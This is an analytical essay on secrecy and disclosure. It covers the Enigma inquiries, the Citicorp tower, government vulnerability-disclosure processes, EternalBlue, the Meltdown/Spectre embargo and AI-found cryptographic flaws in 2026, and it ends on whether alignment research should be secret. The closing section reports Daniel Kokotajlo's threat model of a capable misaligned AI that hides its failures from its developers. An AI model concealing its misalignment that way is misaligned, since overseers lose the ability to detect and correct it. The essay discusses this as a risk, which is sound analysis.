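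Publication did not cover the second layer of encryption that some users add, which runs all the way from one radio to another. ETSI had pointed to this layer as protection for anyone worried about the first. In August 2025 the same Dutch researchers reported that one version of it, which they had again extracted from a radio, cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length that had made DES obsolete. They also found that an official fix for one of the 2023 flaws did not work. ETSI replied that the second layer was not part of its standard. An industry association had produced it and kept the design confidential.

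### Why the German navy trusted Enigma

The German armed forces used the Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War, and the British read much of its traffic. German officers suspected this several times and investigated, but each time they concluded that the machine was secure.

Germany had capable cryptanalysts. Its naval codebreakers read the cipher that Allied convoys used for much of the war, and some German cryptanalysts knew that Enigma was breakable in theory but thought the effort would be impractical.

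The Enigma cipher machine seemed secure because it had so many possible settings. In the army and air force version, an operator chose three rotors from five and put them in order, which gives 60 arrangements. Each arrangement had 17,576 starting positions, and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters could be wired in about 150 trillion ways. Multiplying these gives roughly 159 quintillion settings.

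British codebreakers avoided searching every Enigma setting by guessing a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the opening of a weather report. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, which helped them find where the phrase could fit. An electromechanical device, the bombe, then tested the rotor positions and rejected any that led to a contradiction. Because the logic dealt with the plugboard at the same time, the bombes had to run through only about a million rotor settings. The German figure correctly measured the difficulty of trying every setting, but nobody was attacking Enigma that way.

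The German navy's inquiries began with particular losses. In the summer of 1941, soon after sinking the battleship *Bismarck*, the British caught a string of supply ships. In early 1943, Allied reports decoded by the Germans showed that the Allies knew suspiciously well where U-boats were, and that August a warning arrived through Switzerland that the Allies were reading naval messages. The investigators could always find another explanation, such as radar, direction-finding, a captured document or a spy. Many of these explanations were partly true, and the British encouraged them by sending an aircraft to "discover" a ship before attacking it.

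Erhard Maertens, who led the main naval inquiries, also headed the communications service responsible for the ciphers. If he had found that the British had broken Enigma, he would have been condemning his own service's work, and the navy would have had to replace its machines in the middle of a war. Even an honest person who is responsible for a system will naturally ask for proof that it has failed, whereas an independent reviewer might ask for proof that it hasn't.

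The inquiries did some good. The navy kept tightening its procedures, and in February 1942 it gave the Atlantic U-boats a machine with a fourth rotor, which shut the Allies out for about ten months. The British were not much better at judging their own security. They left the convoy cipher in use until mid-1943, and it was evidence from decoded German messages that finally convinced them that it was insecure.

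The Germans assumed that the enemy had the Enigma machine, as Kerckhoffs would have advised, but their estimate of the attack was wrong. They could hardly have published Enigma messages and asked for help, but they could have given a separate team of their own codebreakers real messages, a large budget and a reward for decrypting them. Members of a trusted group can check each other's work independently if some of them gain by proving the others wrong. The agency with the broken cipher could test its repair the same way, and whoever chooses and pays an AI company's auditors faces a similar choice.

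### The Citicorp tower

In 1978 a small group kept a dangerous flaw secret and repaired it. Citicorp's new 59-storey headquarters in Manhattan stood on tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, to leave room for a church. Its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, had checked the frame against wind blowing straight at one side, as the building code required. After engineering students raised questions, he reviewed the design for winds that strike a corner and push on two sides at once.

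LeMessurier calculated that these winds raised the force in some of the main braces by 40 percent. The builders had also bolted the joints instead of welding them, which made the joints much weaker than he had intended. He concluded that a storm of the kind that hits New York about once every 16 years could bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the heavy sliding weight that damped its swaying. With the weight working, it would take a storm of the kind that hits about once every 55 years.

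He told the architect, the insurers, the bank and the city. From August to October, welders attached steel plates over the joints at night, while weather forecasters watched for storms and officials prepared an evacuation plan. Early in September a hurricane approached and then turned out to sea. The bank said publicly that it was strengthening the joints, but didn't say that the tower might fall. A newspaper strike helped keep reporters away, and the public first heard the full story in 1995, from a *New Yorker* article.

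The group didn't need more people to think of a solution, because any competent engineer could see that the joints needed steel plates. It also included people with no reason to protect LeMessurier. The bank brought in a rival engineer, Leslie Robertson, who was more pessimistic about the danger, and city officials could have ordered everyone out. LeMessurier had strong reasons to keep quiet, and by his own account he considered it. If he had kept quiet and no great storm had come, the tower's flaw would not be famous. Engineers of other buildings may well have kept quiet about flaws they found.

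Secrecy was less useful here than it is for a cipher, because revealing the flaw wouldn't make a dangerous storm more likely. Its main benefits were to avoid panic and to spare the bank and the engineer embarrassment, while the people who lived and worked nearby bore the risk. If storms were spread evenly over the year, LeMessurier's figures would imply about a 1.6 percent chance of a dangerous storm during three months of repairs with the damper off, or 0.5 percent with it on. The repairs took place in hurricane season, so the real risk was probably higher. Residents might have accepted that risk, but nobody asked them. Secrecy also kept other engineers from learning from the mistake for 17 years.

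Evidence on whether LeMessurier was right came even later, in 2019, when engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a study using modern wind-tunnel data and computer methods. They found that winds striking the corners threatened the tower less than he had believed, and suggested re-examining whether it had needed the repairs at all. The decision to weld was not foolish, since he had to act on the methods of 1978 with hurricanes on the way. But engineering courses have taught the case for decades as a narrow escape from disaster, and that account may rest on a calculation that few outsiders had been able to check.

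## How do organisations decide whom to tell about a security flaw?

William LeMessurier had no procedure to follow when he decided whom to tell about the flaw in the Citicorp tower. Intelligence agencies and technology companies make such decisions regularly because they keep finding flaws in widely used software, and some have written down how they choose.

An intelligence agency has a reason for silence that LeMessurier lacked. A flaw that endangers its own citizens also lets it spy on foreigners who use the same software, and a manufacturer that learns of the flaw will fix it for everybody.

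### The American process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws. "Equities" here means the interests that different parts of the government have in a flaw. The Obama administration set up the process, but the White House didn't publish its charter until November 2017, after years of complaints about secrecy. Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that the complaints grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools from the NSA.

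An agency has to submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known. The flaw then goes before a board whose members come from seven departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury), the CIA, the White House budget office and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, handles the board's paperwork.

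The charter lists defensive factors first. Members consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely attackers are to learn of the flaw, and whether the manufacturer can fix it and users will install the fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying and police work, and consider whether the agency could get the same information another way. They also consider how the government's relations with companies and allies would change if people learned it had kept the flaw secret.

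The board discloses a flaw by default, unless there is an overriding reason to keep it secret for intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. It tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. If it decides to disclose, the manufacturer should normally be told within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision every year.

The biggest exception is for flaws covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations. The agency reports these to the board's chair, but the board may be unable to disclose them. A government that buys an attack tool may therefore have no right to disclose the flaw it exploits. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

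Outsiders can't tell how well the default works. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say whether it had used them first. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that it had kept secret in earlier years and then reconsidered, so the annual reviews do change some decisions. It didn't say how many flaws were still secret, so the 39 could be nearly all the flaws it knew about or a small fraction of them.

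### The British process

Britain published its own process a year after the American charter. GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it sometimes keeps flaws secret. Tech Monitor reported that the test is whether secrecy has a "clear and overriding" national security benefit. A panel of technical experts considers each case first, then a GCHQ board that includes people from other parts of government. The hardest decisions go to the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm.

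SecurityWeek considers the American and British processes almost identical. Each exempts flaws that the other country has shared, so only the country that found a flaw reviews it, even if the other depends more on the product. The processes differ mainly in who has influence. The American board includes departments that speak for banks, energy companies and trade, whereas in Britain GCHQ dominates and an outside commissioner oversees how it runs the process.

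In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two reasons for not disclosing a flaw. There may be an overriding intelligence case for secrecy, or disclosure might make the product's users less safe. The second reason is the one that would apply to the agency with the broken cipher. Both countries' processes work best when a manufacturer can repair the flaw once told about it, and are much less useful when nobody knows how to fix it.

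Levy also called it naive to say that agencies should disclose everything. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the spies would keep finding flaws and the defenders would be less likely to hear of them. That is a good reason to include defenders in disclosure decisions, but it doesn't show that the people making those decisions strike the right balance.

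### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that used a flaw in Windows to take over computers across a network. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. Staff had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft.

The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. In May a program called WannaCry used the tool to spread to around 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue among other tools, and the White House later put the damage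 at more than $10 billion.

The NSA seems to have misjudged the risk of theft more than the risk of rediscovery. The questions that the White House published in 2014 included how likely someone else was to discover a flaw. The 2017 charter includes the broader question of whether attackers will "discover or acquire" knowledge of it. Using a flaw also exposes it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of related NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, and suggested that the group had copied them from an NSA attack.

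Reviewing flaws one at a time makes theft look less serious than it is. If an agency stores 50 flaws together and there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone will steal them all, each flaw looks fairly safe on its own. But every flaw the board decides to keep would make that theft more damaging.

WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released a fix, and many victims had not installed it. This weakens the case against the NSA only a little, because far more of those computers would have had the fix by 2017 if Microsoft had heard about the flaw five years earlier. It is harder to say whether the intelligence was worth the damage, since the people who know what the NSA learned can't discuss it.

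### How often do others find the same flaw?

Two studies in 2017 estimated how often outsiders rediscover a secret flaw, with very different results. For one of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined 207 attack tools that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016, each using a flaw unknown to the manufacturer. They estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection each year. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

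*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, uses records of more than 4,300 serious flaws reported in web browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. It estimates that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the figure was already 20 percent after 90 days.

| Chance of rediscovery in one year | Chance in five years, if the rate is constant |
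|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 56% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 67% |

An agency that trusts RAND's figure can reasonably hope to keep a flaw to itself for five years, while one that trusts the other study should expect someone else to find it in that time. The higher rate would also roughly triple the best group size in the cipher model.

The studies disagree partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND studied flaws from specialists, who chose ones that were useful for attacks and likely to last. The other study drew largely on public reporting schemes, where many people search the same popular programs with similar tools and often find the same easy flaws.

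The two studies also counted different events. RAND could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so it missed any foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to the manufacturer, which can be counted even when nobody publishes the flaw. But duplicates mostly arrive before the fix, so their records are little help in estimating how often people would find a flaw that stayed unfixed for years.

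RAND's lower figure, 5.7 percent, is probably best read as a minimum for a stockpile of carefully chosen flaws. In RAND's own results, a quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, or roughly 17 percent a year. Some of these may have become unusable for other reasons, such as a manufacturer rewriting the code, but the agency loses the flaw either way.

### Meltdown and Spectre

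Companies that want a flaw fixed must tell enough people to prepare the repairs without alerting attackers. They usually do this through an embargo, an agreed period in which only a trusted group knows about the flaw.

On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about design flaws in their processors. The flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, could let one program read another's data, and they affected most of the world's computers. Since nobody could replace all those chips, the makers of operating systems had to write software to work around the flaws.

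The chip makers don't seem to have published a full list of the companies they told. In January 2018, a committee of the House of Representatives wrote to seven companies about the embargo: Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. Others knew too, including several companies that sell Linux, the operating system that runs most internet servers. Arm told senators that it had begun notifying customers, including some in China, within ten days.

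The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news. Intel told Congress it had not warned the team because it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them. A partly government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which many organisations rely on for advice, also had no warning. It first told people to replace their processors, then withdrew that advice and recommended software updates.

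Smaller cloud companies found out at the same time as the public, and several set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard in late December, but those of OpenBSD, which is known for its emphasis on security, got no advance notice. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, told the website iTWire that informing only the biggest companies was "selective disclosure", not responsible disclosure, and that everyone else had suffered as a result.

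One argument for caution about OpenBSD was that earlier in 2017 it had released a fix for a serious Wi-Fi flaw well before the embargo ended. The researcher who found the flaw said he would give OpenBSD less notice in future. De Raadt replied that the researcher had agreed to the early fix. It is not known whether this dispute influenced the chip makers' choice.

Even people inside the embargo could not always talk to each other. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of Linux, said in 2018 that Intel had dealt separately with the companies that sell Linux and stopped them from working together until the last week of December. Each company wrote its own fix, and the volunteers who maintain the version of Linux that many servers use had little time to prepare. Keeping the companies apart did little to protect the secret, because they already knew it.

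The embargo ended after 216 days, six days earlier than planned. Linux developers discuss their changes in public, so they could not hide a large, urgent change that slowed computers down and came with unusually little explanation, and technical writers noticed it. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote in a public message that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and briefly explained why, which gave readers a rough idea of where to look. The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January, and a researcher in Amsterdam soon posted evidence that he had reproduced the attack. Google and the chip makers went public on 3 January.

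Other people independently found the flaws during those seven months. Teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus each discovered Meltdown, and Paul Kocher, an American cryptographer, discovered Spectre. They all reported their findings to the manufacturers, but nobody knows how many others found the flaws and did not report them.

Some of the repairs were also faulty, even after seven months of secrecy. Some of Microsoft's updates stopped computers with AMD chips from starting, and in late January Intel told customers to stop installing one of its own fixes because it caused unexpected restarts. A wider group might have caught these faults, but the secret would probably have come out sooner.

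### The lattice papers of November 2026

AI companies now also have to decide whom to tell about flaws that their own models find. On 15 November 2026, about 20 cryptographers were preparing for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft in their group chat. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* reports that the message was informal and asked them to share the draft only with close collaborators.

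The draft concerned lattice cryptography, a family of ciphers based on grids of points in many dimensions. Two new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to protect data against future quantum computers. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had found a quantum method that could in theory solve some of the underlying problems much faster. But the method is faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and reviewers told NPR that the attack would need a machine with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

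The mathematics stayed private for two weeks, but word got out that something was being kept secret. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an organiser renamed a workshop session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which only encouraged speculation. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the almost empty website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. A cryptocurrency founder who had been briefed published a scrambled fingerprint of the paper's title, apparently to prove later that they had known it. Somebody had recovered the title by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

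Outsiders had correctly guessed that Anthropic was holding something back, but many were wrong about what it was. The rumour was that an AI company had broken RSA, the cipher that protects much of the internet. Elon Musk repeated it to nearly 240 million followers, and companies spent a weekend preparing for an emergency unrelated to the paper.

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. The review group, 21 cryptographers acting in a personal capacity, released its *Initial Assessment* the same day. The group found that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. It advised people to keep moving to the standards, because those who delayed would still be using older ciphers that a much smaller quantum computer could break. It also recommended combining ciphers based on different mathematics and building systems whose ciphers are easy to replace. On 3 December the US standards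 agency, NIST, reaffirmed its confidence in the standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ciphers, though Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* noted that the agency gave no new dates.

According to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, saw little reason to keep a result with no immediate consequences secret for so long. There was some reason at first, because a correct proof doesn't settle what a result means for security, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When*, and experts had to work that out. But those experts began discussing the result with each other the morning after they got the draft, and secrecy protected very little once they agreed that the attack was impractical.

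The bigger mistake was to have no fixed release date and no public statement. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University, a member of the review group, told CNN that the date kept moving and that the news wasn't the group's to share. One sentence saying that RSA was unaffected would have prevented most of the panic without helping an attacker. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, similarly reassured people about cryptocurrencies on his own initiative, and afterwards asked why this had been left to people like him.

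In 2025, Google's security researchers began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when their 90-day deadline expires, but not how the flaw works. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* proposes a similar approach for cryptography, with short, dated statements of what experts know, what has to stay confidential and what people should do.

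### A warning that left out the problem

Two days after Anthropic published its papers, the NSA issued a more serious warning about separate discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government. It called the threat to ciphers in use significant and urged an immediate move to newer ones, but it did not describe the discoveries. Britain's NCSC confirmed a new and "valid" finding about ciphers in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, but it also gave no details.

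*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing the matter with the government since the summer. They had not broken the ciphers but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency.

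Engineers can install a newer cipher without knowing what is wrong with the old one, so officials could avoid describing the flaw. The NSA and IBM had gone further in the 1970s, when they built a defence against differential cryptanalysis into a new cipher and said nothing. Officials couldn't stay silent in 2026, because thousands of organisations had to replace the old cipher themselves and needed a reason to hurry.

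People who can't see the evidence can't judge how urgently to act. According to iDNES.cz's *NÚKIB*, the Czech cyber agency said that no public research showed the matter had become more urgent, and that it would change its advice only in response to specific findings. Britain kept its targets of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. American agencies sent mixed messages. On the day of its warning, the NSA also said in a joint statement with two other agencies that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, a security executive reconciles the two by noting that an adversary can record messages now and decrypt them years later, so data that must stay secret for decades is already at risk.

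Advice can also give away part of a secret. The NSA listed older ciphers that were still acceptable for now, and readers looked for ciphers missing from the list. Within two days Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, concluded that the weakness affected a common family of ciphers at its usual key size, and Google and Mozilla announced they were moving away from one of these ciphers. This is much less than an attacker needs, but a rival laboratory could use it to decide where to search.

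Wang also suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness for a decade and warned the public only when AI made the secret impossible to keep. There is no proof of this, and the agency's 2015 advice has other possible explanations. But the equities process should work this way. Even if a flaw was worth keeping secret when few others could find it, the agency has to tell defenders once several companies can.

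### Does AI make embargoes less useful?

AI probably makes rediscovery faster. Two people who give the same model the same code are more likely to find the same flaw than two experts with different training, and they can search much more code. If the chance of rediscovery is 17.5 percent a year, the middle of the range in *Taking Stock*, it is about 5 percent over a 90-day embargo. If AI made rediscovery ten times faster, that chance would rise to about 38 percent, and cutting the embargo to 30 days would lower it to about 15 percent.

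A shorter embargo helps only if defenders can also work faster. AI can write and test repairs, but people still have to check its work and install the repairs. In July 2026 Anthropic published an improved attack on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Claude had developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

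| Flaw | How long the secret lasted after the first private report | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| TETRA radios, 2021–23 | 19 months | Planned publication |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | 7 months | Outsiders guessed |
| HAWK, a proposed signature method, 2026 | 4 to 8 weeks | Planned publication |
| Anthropic's lattice result, 2026 | 15 days from the workshop draft | Publication amid rumours |
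| Undisclosed findings on current ciphers, 2026 | Months | Still secret in early December |

AI found the flaws behind both short embargoes, but neither case shows that anyone had to hurry because of AI. HAWK was only a candidate for a standard, so its designers could withdraw it instead of repairing it. They withdrew it within a day of publication, but had been checking the attack since June, according to qtonicquantum, a newsletter on quantum security. The lattice result needed no repair. The undisclosed findings do require people to replace something, and they have already been kept secret for months.

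Embargoes on ordinary software flaws can still work when AI finds the flaws. In October 2026 an AI scan found a flaw that could crash the main Bitcoin software, and its developers released a fix before publicly describing the flaw. When a fix takes days, there is little time for anyone else to find the flaw, even if rediscovery happens at ten times the old rate. Embargoes work much less well for the ciphers, because replacing them takes years and no embargo can plausibly last that long. For flaws in ciphers, it makes more sense to announce early which systems to replace and withhold only the details of the attack.

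For now, a few companies own the strongest AI models, so officials have an unusual way to slow the rediscovery of a flaw. They can ask the companies most likely to find it to stop looking. The Standard relayed a report that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption, for fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But a pause does not bind foreign laboratories, and it also stops work that defenders need. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer in the review group, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack ciphers, because only ciphers that survive deserve trust.

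The replacements need that testing too. Anthropic said its results had lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that Chris Peikert, another member of the group, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to report the attacks that failed. A list of failed attacks would help people decide which ciphers to adopt, and would be much less useful to an attacker than a successful attack.

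## Should the hardest problems of AI alignment be worked on in secret?

The main reason some researchers want to do alignment work in secret is that a better understanding of how to control an AI system might be very useful to somebody who wants to build a more powerful one.

The general problem of alignment has been public for decades. An organisation can still hide its researchers' ideas for solving it, or the AI systems in which the problem appears. The best-known advocates of secrecy and their critics disagree less than they seem to, because the advocates have mostly been thinking of the ideas and the critics mostly of the systems.

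### MIRI stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that has studied alignment since about 2003. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit they expected. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen in a field where researchers routinely put their papers online.

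MIRI's main worry was that nobody can predict what a good alignment idea will lead to. It gave the example of interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it can't help anyone build a more powerful machine. MIRI's other example was probability theory, which can't recognise images by itself, but the people who developed image recognition relied on it. If alignment ideas are like interval arithmetic, researchers should spread them as widely as possible, but publishing ideas that are like probability theory might speed up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Finding out which kind an idea is can take years, so MIRI preferred to wait before publishing.

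MIRI accepted that this argument is weaker if very advanced AI is close, because a theoretical idea would have little time to influence it. The argument may still apply in 2026, even if such AI is close, because AI systems now do a good deal of AI research themselves and may turn an idea into a working method much faster.

The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Staff who feared that an idea might be dangerous tended to avoid thinking about it. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea and work out whether it was dangerous only if they wanted to release it. Before the policy, MIRI had reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to publish one result about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

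These reports are weak evidence for secrecy, because a retreat changes much more than who will hear the results. MIRI itself wrote two years later that small retreats seem to produce unusually good conversations, presumably largely because they are new and short.

Soares also thought that outsiders would gain little from half-finished work. He compared it to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which ran to hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations, but the example supports openness at least as well as secrecy. Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, and if Faraday had shared his notebooks only with a trusted group, Maxwell might not have been in it.

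MIRI openly acknowledged the policy's drawbacks. It expected more difficulty recruiting researchers, getting useful criticism from outside and persuading donors that its work deserved support. It also expected to help other alignment researchers less and to face the expense and awkwardness of keeping secrets. It still expected the policy to speed up its research overall.

### Closing interpretability research

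Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models. Many people can contribute to this in small steps, so it has more to gain from openness than MIRI's theoretical work did. Soares later argued that even interpretability research should become private if it starts to reveal how to make models significantly more capable.

He admitted that sharing less widely slows research. He also admitted that publishing could, in principle, bring dangerous AI sooner and still improve the odds of surviving it, though he doubted that it would. Suppose that in secret, solving alignment would take ten more years and dangerous AI would arrive in eight. If publishing cut the time for alignment to six years and the time for dangerous AI to seven, alignment would be solved in time. If dangerous AI instead arrived in five years, alignment would still be a year too late. Nobody knows the real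 numbers, so people who agree on the principle can easily disagree about whether to publish a particular paper.

Soares did not want to make interpretability research secret immediately, because he thought it was not yet near any dangerous insight and that secrecy would make it harder to attract new people. But he expected that if the research ever succeeded well enough to matter, it would lead to serious improvements in AI before it solved alignment. He preferred a network of researchers from different organisations who would share everything with one another and promise not to use it to build more powerful systems. He also thought it far more urgent to stop publishing research whose only purpose was to make AI more capable.

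In the cipher model's terms, Soares's network would be a large trusted group with a low leak rate. Recruiting for it could be difficult. Alignment researchers discussing a similar arrangement, in which independent researchers sign an agreement to see companies' private work, point out that academics and doctoral students need to publish. That would leave a much smaller pool of people free to join.

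A promise not to use an idea is also harder to keep at some organisations than at others. MIRI was not building commercial AI models, but at an AI company the interpretability team works alongside the people who train the next model. Keeping a finding secret there stops competitors from using it, but not the company itself. That protects the company's lead, which may be valuable for safety, but it doesn't stop the finding from speeding up AI development.

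### Why a lead might matter for safety

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what happens when developers release their code, algorithms and findings as soon as they can. He thought the most serious drawback was that the race between them would become closer.

Suppose a company needs six months to design and test safety controls after its most advanced system is otherwise finished. If it is nine months ahead of its competitors, it can wait and still be ahead. But if openness has cut its lead to three months, waiting means letting a competitor, perhaps a less careful one, overtake it. The same problem arises if the controls make the system worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. More competitors near the front also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without any controls.

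Bostrom weighed this against the help that outsiders could give. He suggested that their help probably benefits work on making an AI system safer more than work on making it more powerful, although secrecy keeps them from contributing to either. Developers can easily measure what a system can do but get much less objective feedback about whether it is safe, so they are more likely to fool themselves about safety. Outsiders are also less likely to profit from a more powerful system, so more of them may choose to work on safety for the public good.

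He noted that the point about motives could reverse for an exceptionally altruistic group, because outsiders might care less about safety than its members. But an organisation will struggle to tell whether it is such a group, since people are no more objective about their own motives than about the safety of their inventions.

Bostrom concluded that sharing safety techniques seems clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much about the rest of the system. MIRI's main worry was that it might. They therefore disagree mostly about which ideas are safe to publish, not about openness in general. A test that shows when a model is lying would probably be safe to publish, while a new theory of how models learn might not be.

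A project could also start out open and become secret later. It would get outside help while publishing has few drawbacks, and keep its lead later, when that matters most. But nobody could then rely on its early openness as a promise to share the benefits of AI. Something like this has happened across the industry. When Bostrom was writing, researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly published their latest work, and OpenAI had made openness part of its identity. OpenAI has since stopped publishing many details of its work.

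### How MIRI's secret project ended

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main secret project had "largely failed". The project had tried to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than gradient descent, the standard method of training a model through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. Nate Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had lost hope in the project, partly because progress was too slow. Soares didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

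In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had come to think that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree on an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans.

This record is embarrassing for an institute that had expected secrecy to speed up its work, but it is weak evidence about whether openness would have done better. Suppose an ambitious project like this one had a 20 percent chance of success in the open. In secret, it would fail 80 percent of the time if secrecy made no difference, and 90 percent of the time if secrecy halved its chances. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing the project fail, put the probability that secrecy halved its chances at only 53 percent.

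Nobody ran the same project in the open for comparison. MIRI was just as pessimistic about most of the approaches that others were pursuing publicly. It was not a neutral judge of those approaches, but nobody else had solved alignment either.

Secrecy made the failure less useful. MIRI's 2020 update gave no technical details, so outsiders couldn't tell which of Soares's three explanations was right, or avoid the same dead end. Some staff still hoped to rescue the project by finding out what had gone wrong. An outsider with the right training might have seen it quickly, as the crystallographer did with the drug company's toxicity problem. MIRI may also have had less to lose by publishing by then, though an idea that fails to solve alignment could still help somebody build a more capable system.

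### Kokotajlo's case against a secret project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to believe that openness about advanced AI was bad for humanity because it would lead to an intense race, which somebody careless or power-hungry would win. In April 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

His argument is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. He guessed that AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent longer, because publicity could provoke a backlash, spur competitors or get the project shut down. Secrecy would also be easier than in the past, since AI would do much of the research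 and fewer people would need to know.

Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for making the system trustworthy and for finding out whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously and which solutions cost too much. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo cites the physicists who had to work out whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

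Kokotajlo then distinguishes between alignment failures that a system would try to hide and failures that it wouldn't. Developers can notice that a chatbot gives bad medical advice and retrain it. But a single failure could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its developers, has access to their computers and tries to stop them from noticing what is wrong. He expects a hurried project to produce at least a few failures of this kind, and he thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

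This is a forecast, and he has no way to calculate how likely it is. A footnote gives rough odds, but it divides them among seven outcomes when he has defined only six, and they add up to 95 percent. The argument doesn't depend on these odds, because it requires only a substantial chance that a small group under pressure will misjudge something that is hard to measure. Chernobyl and Enigma are good evidence for that.

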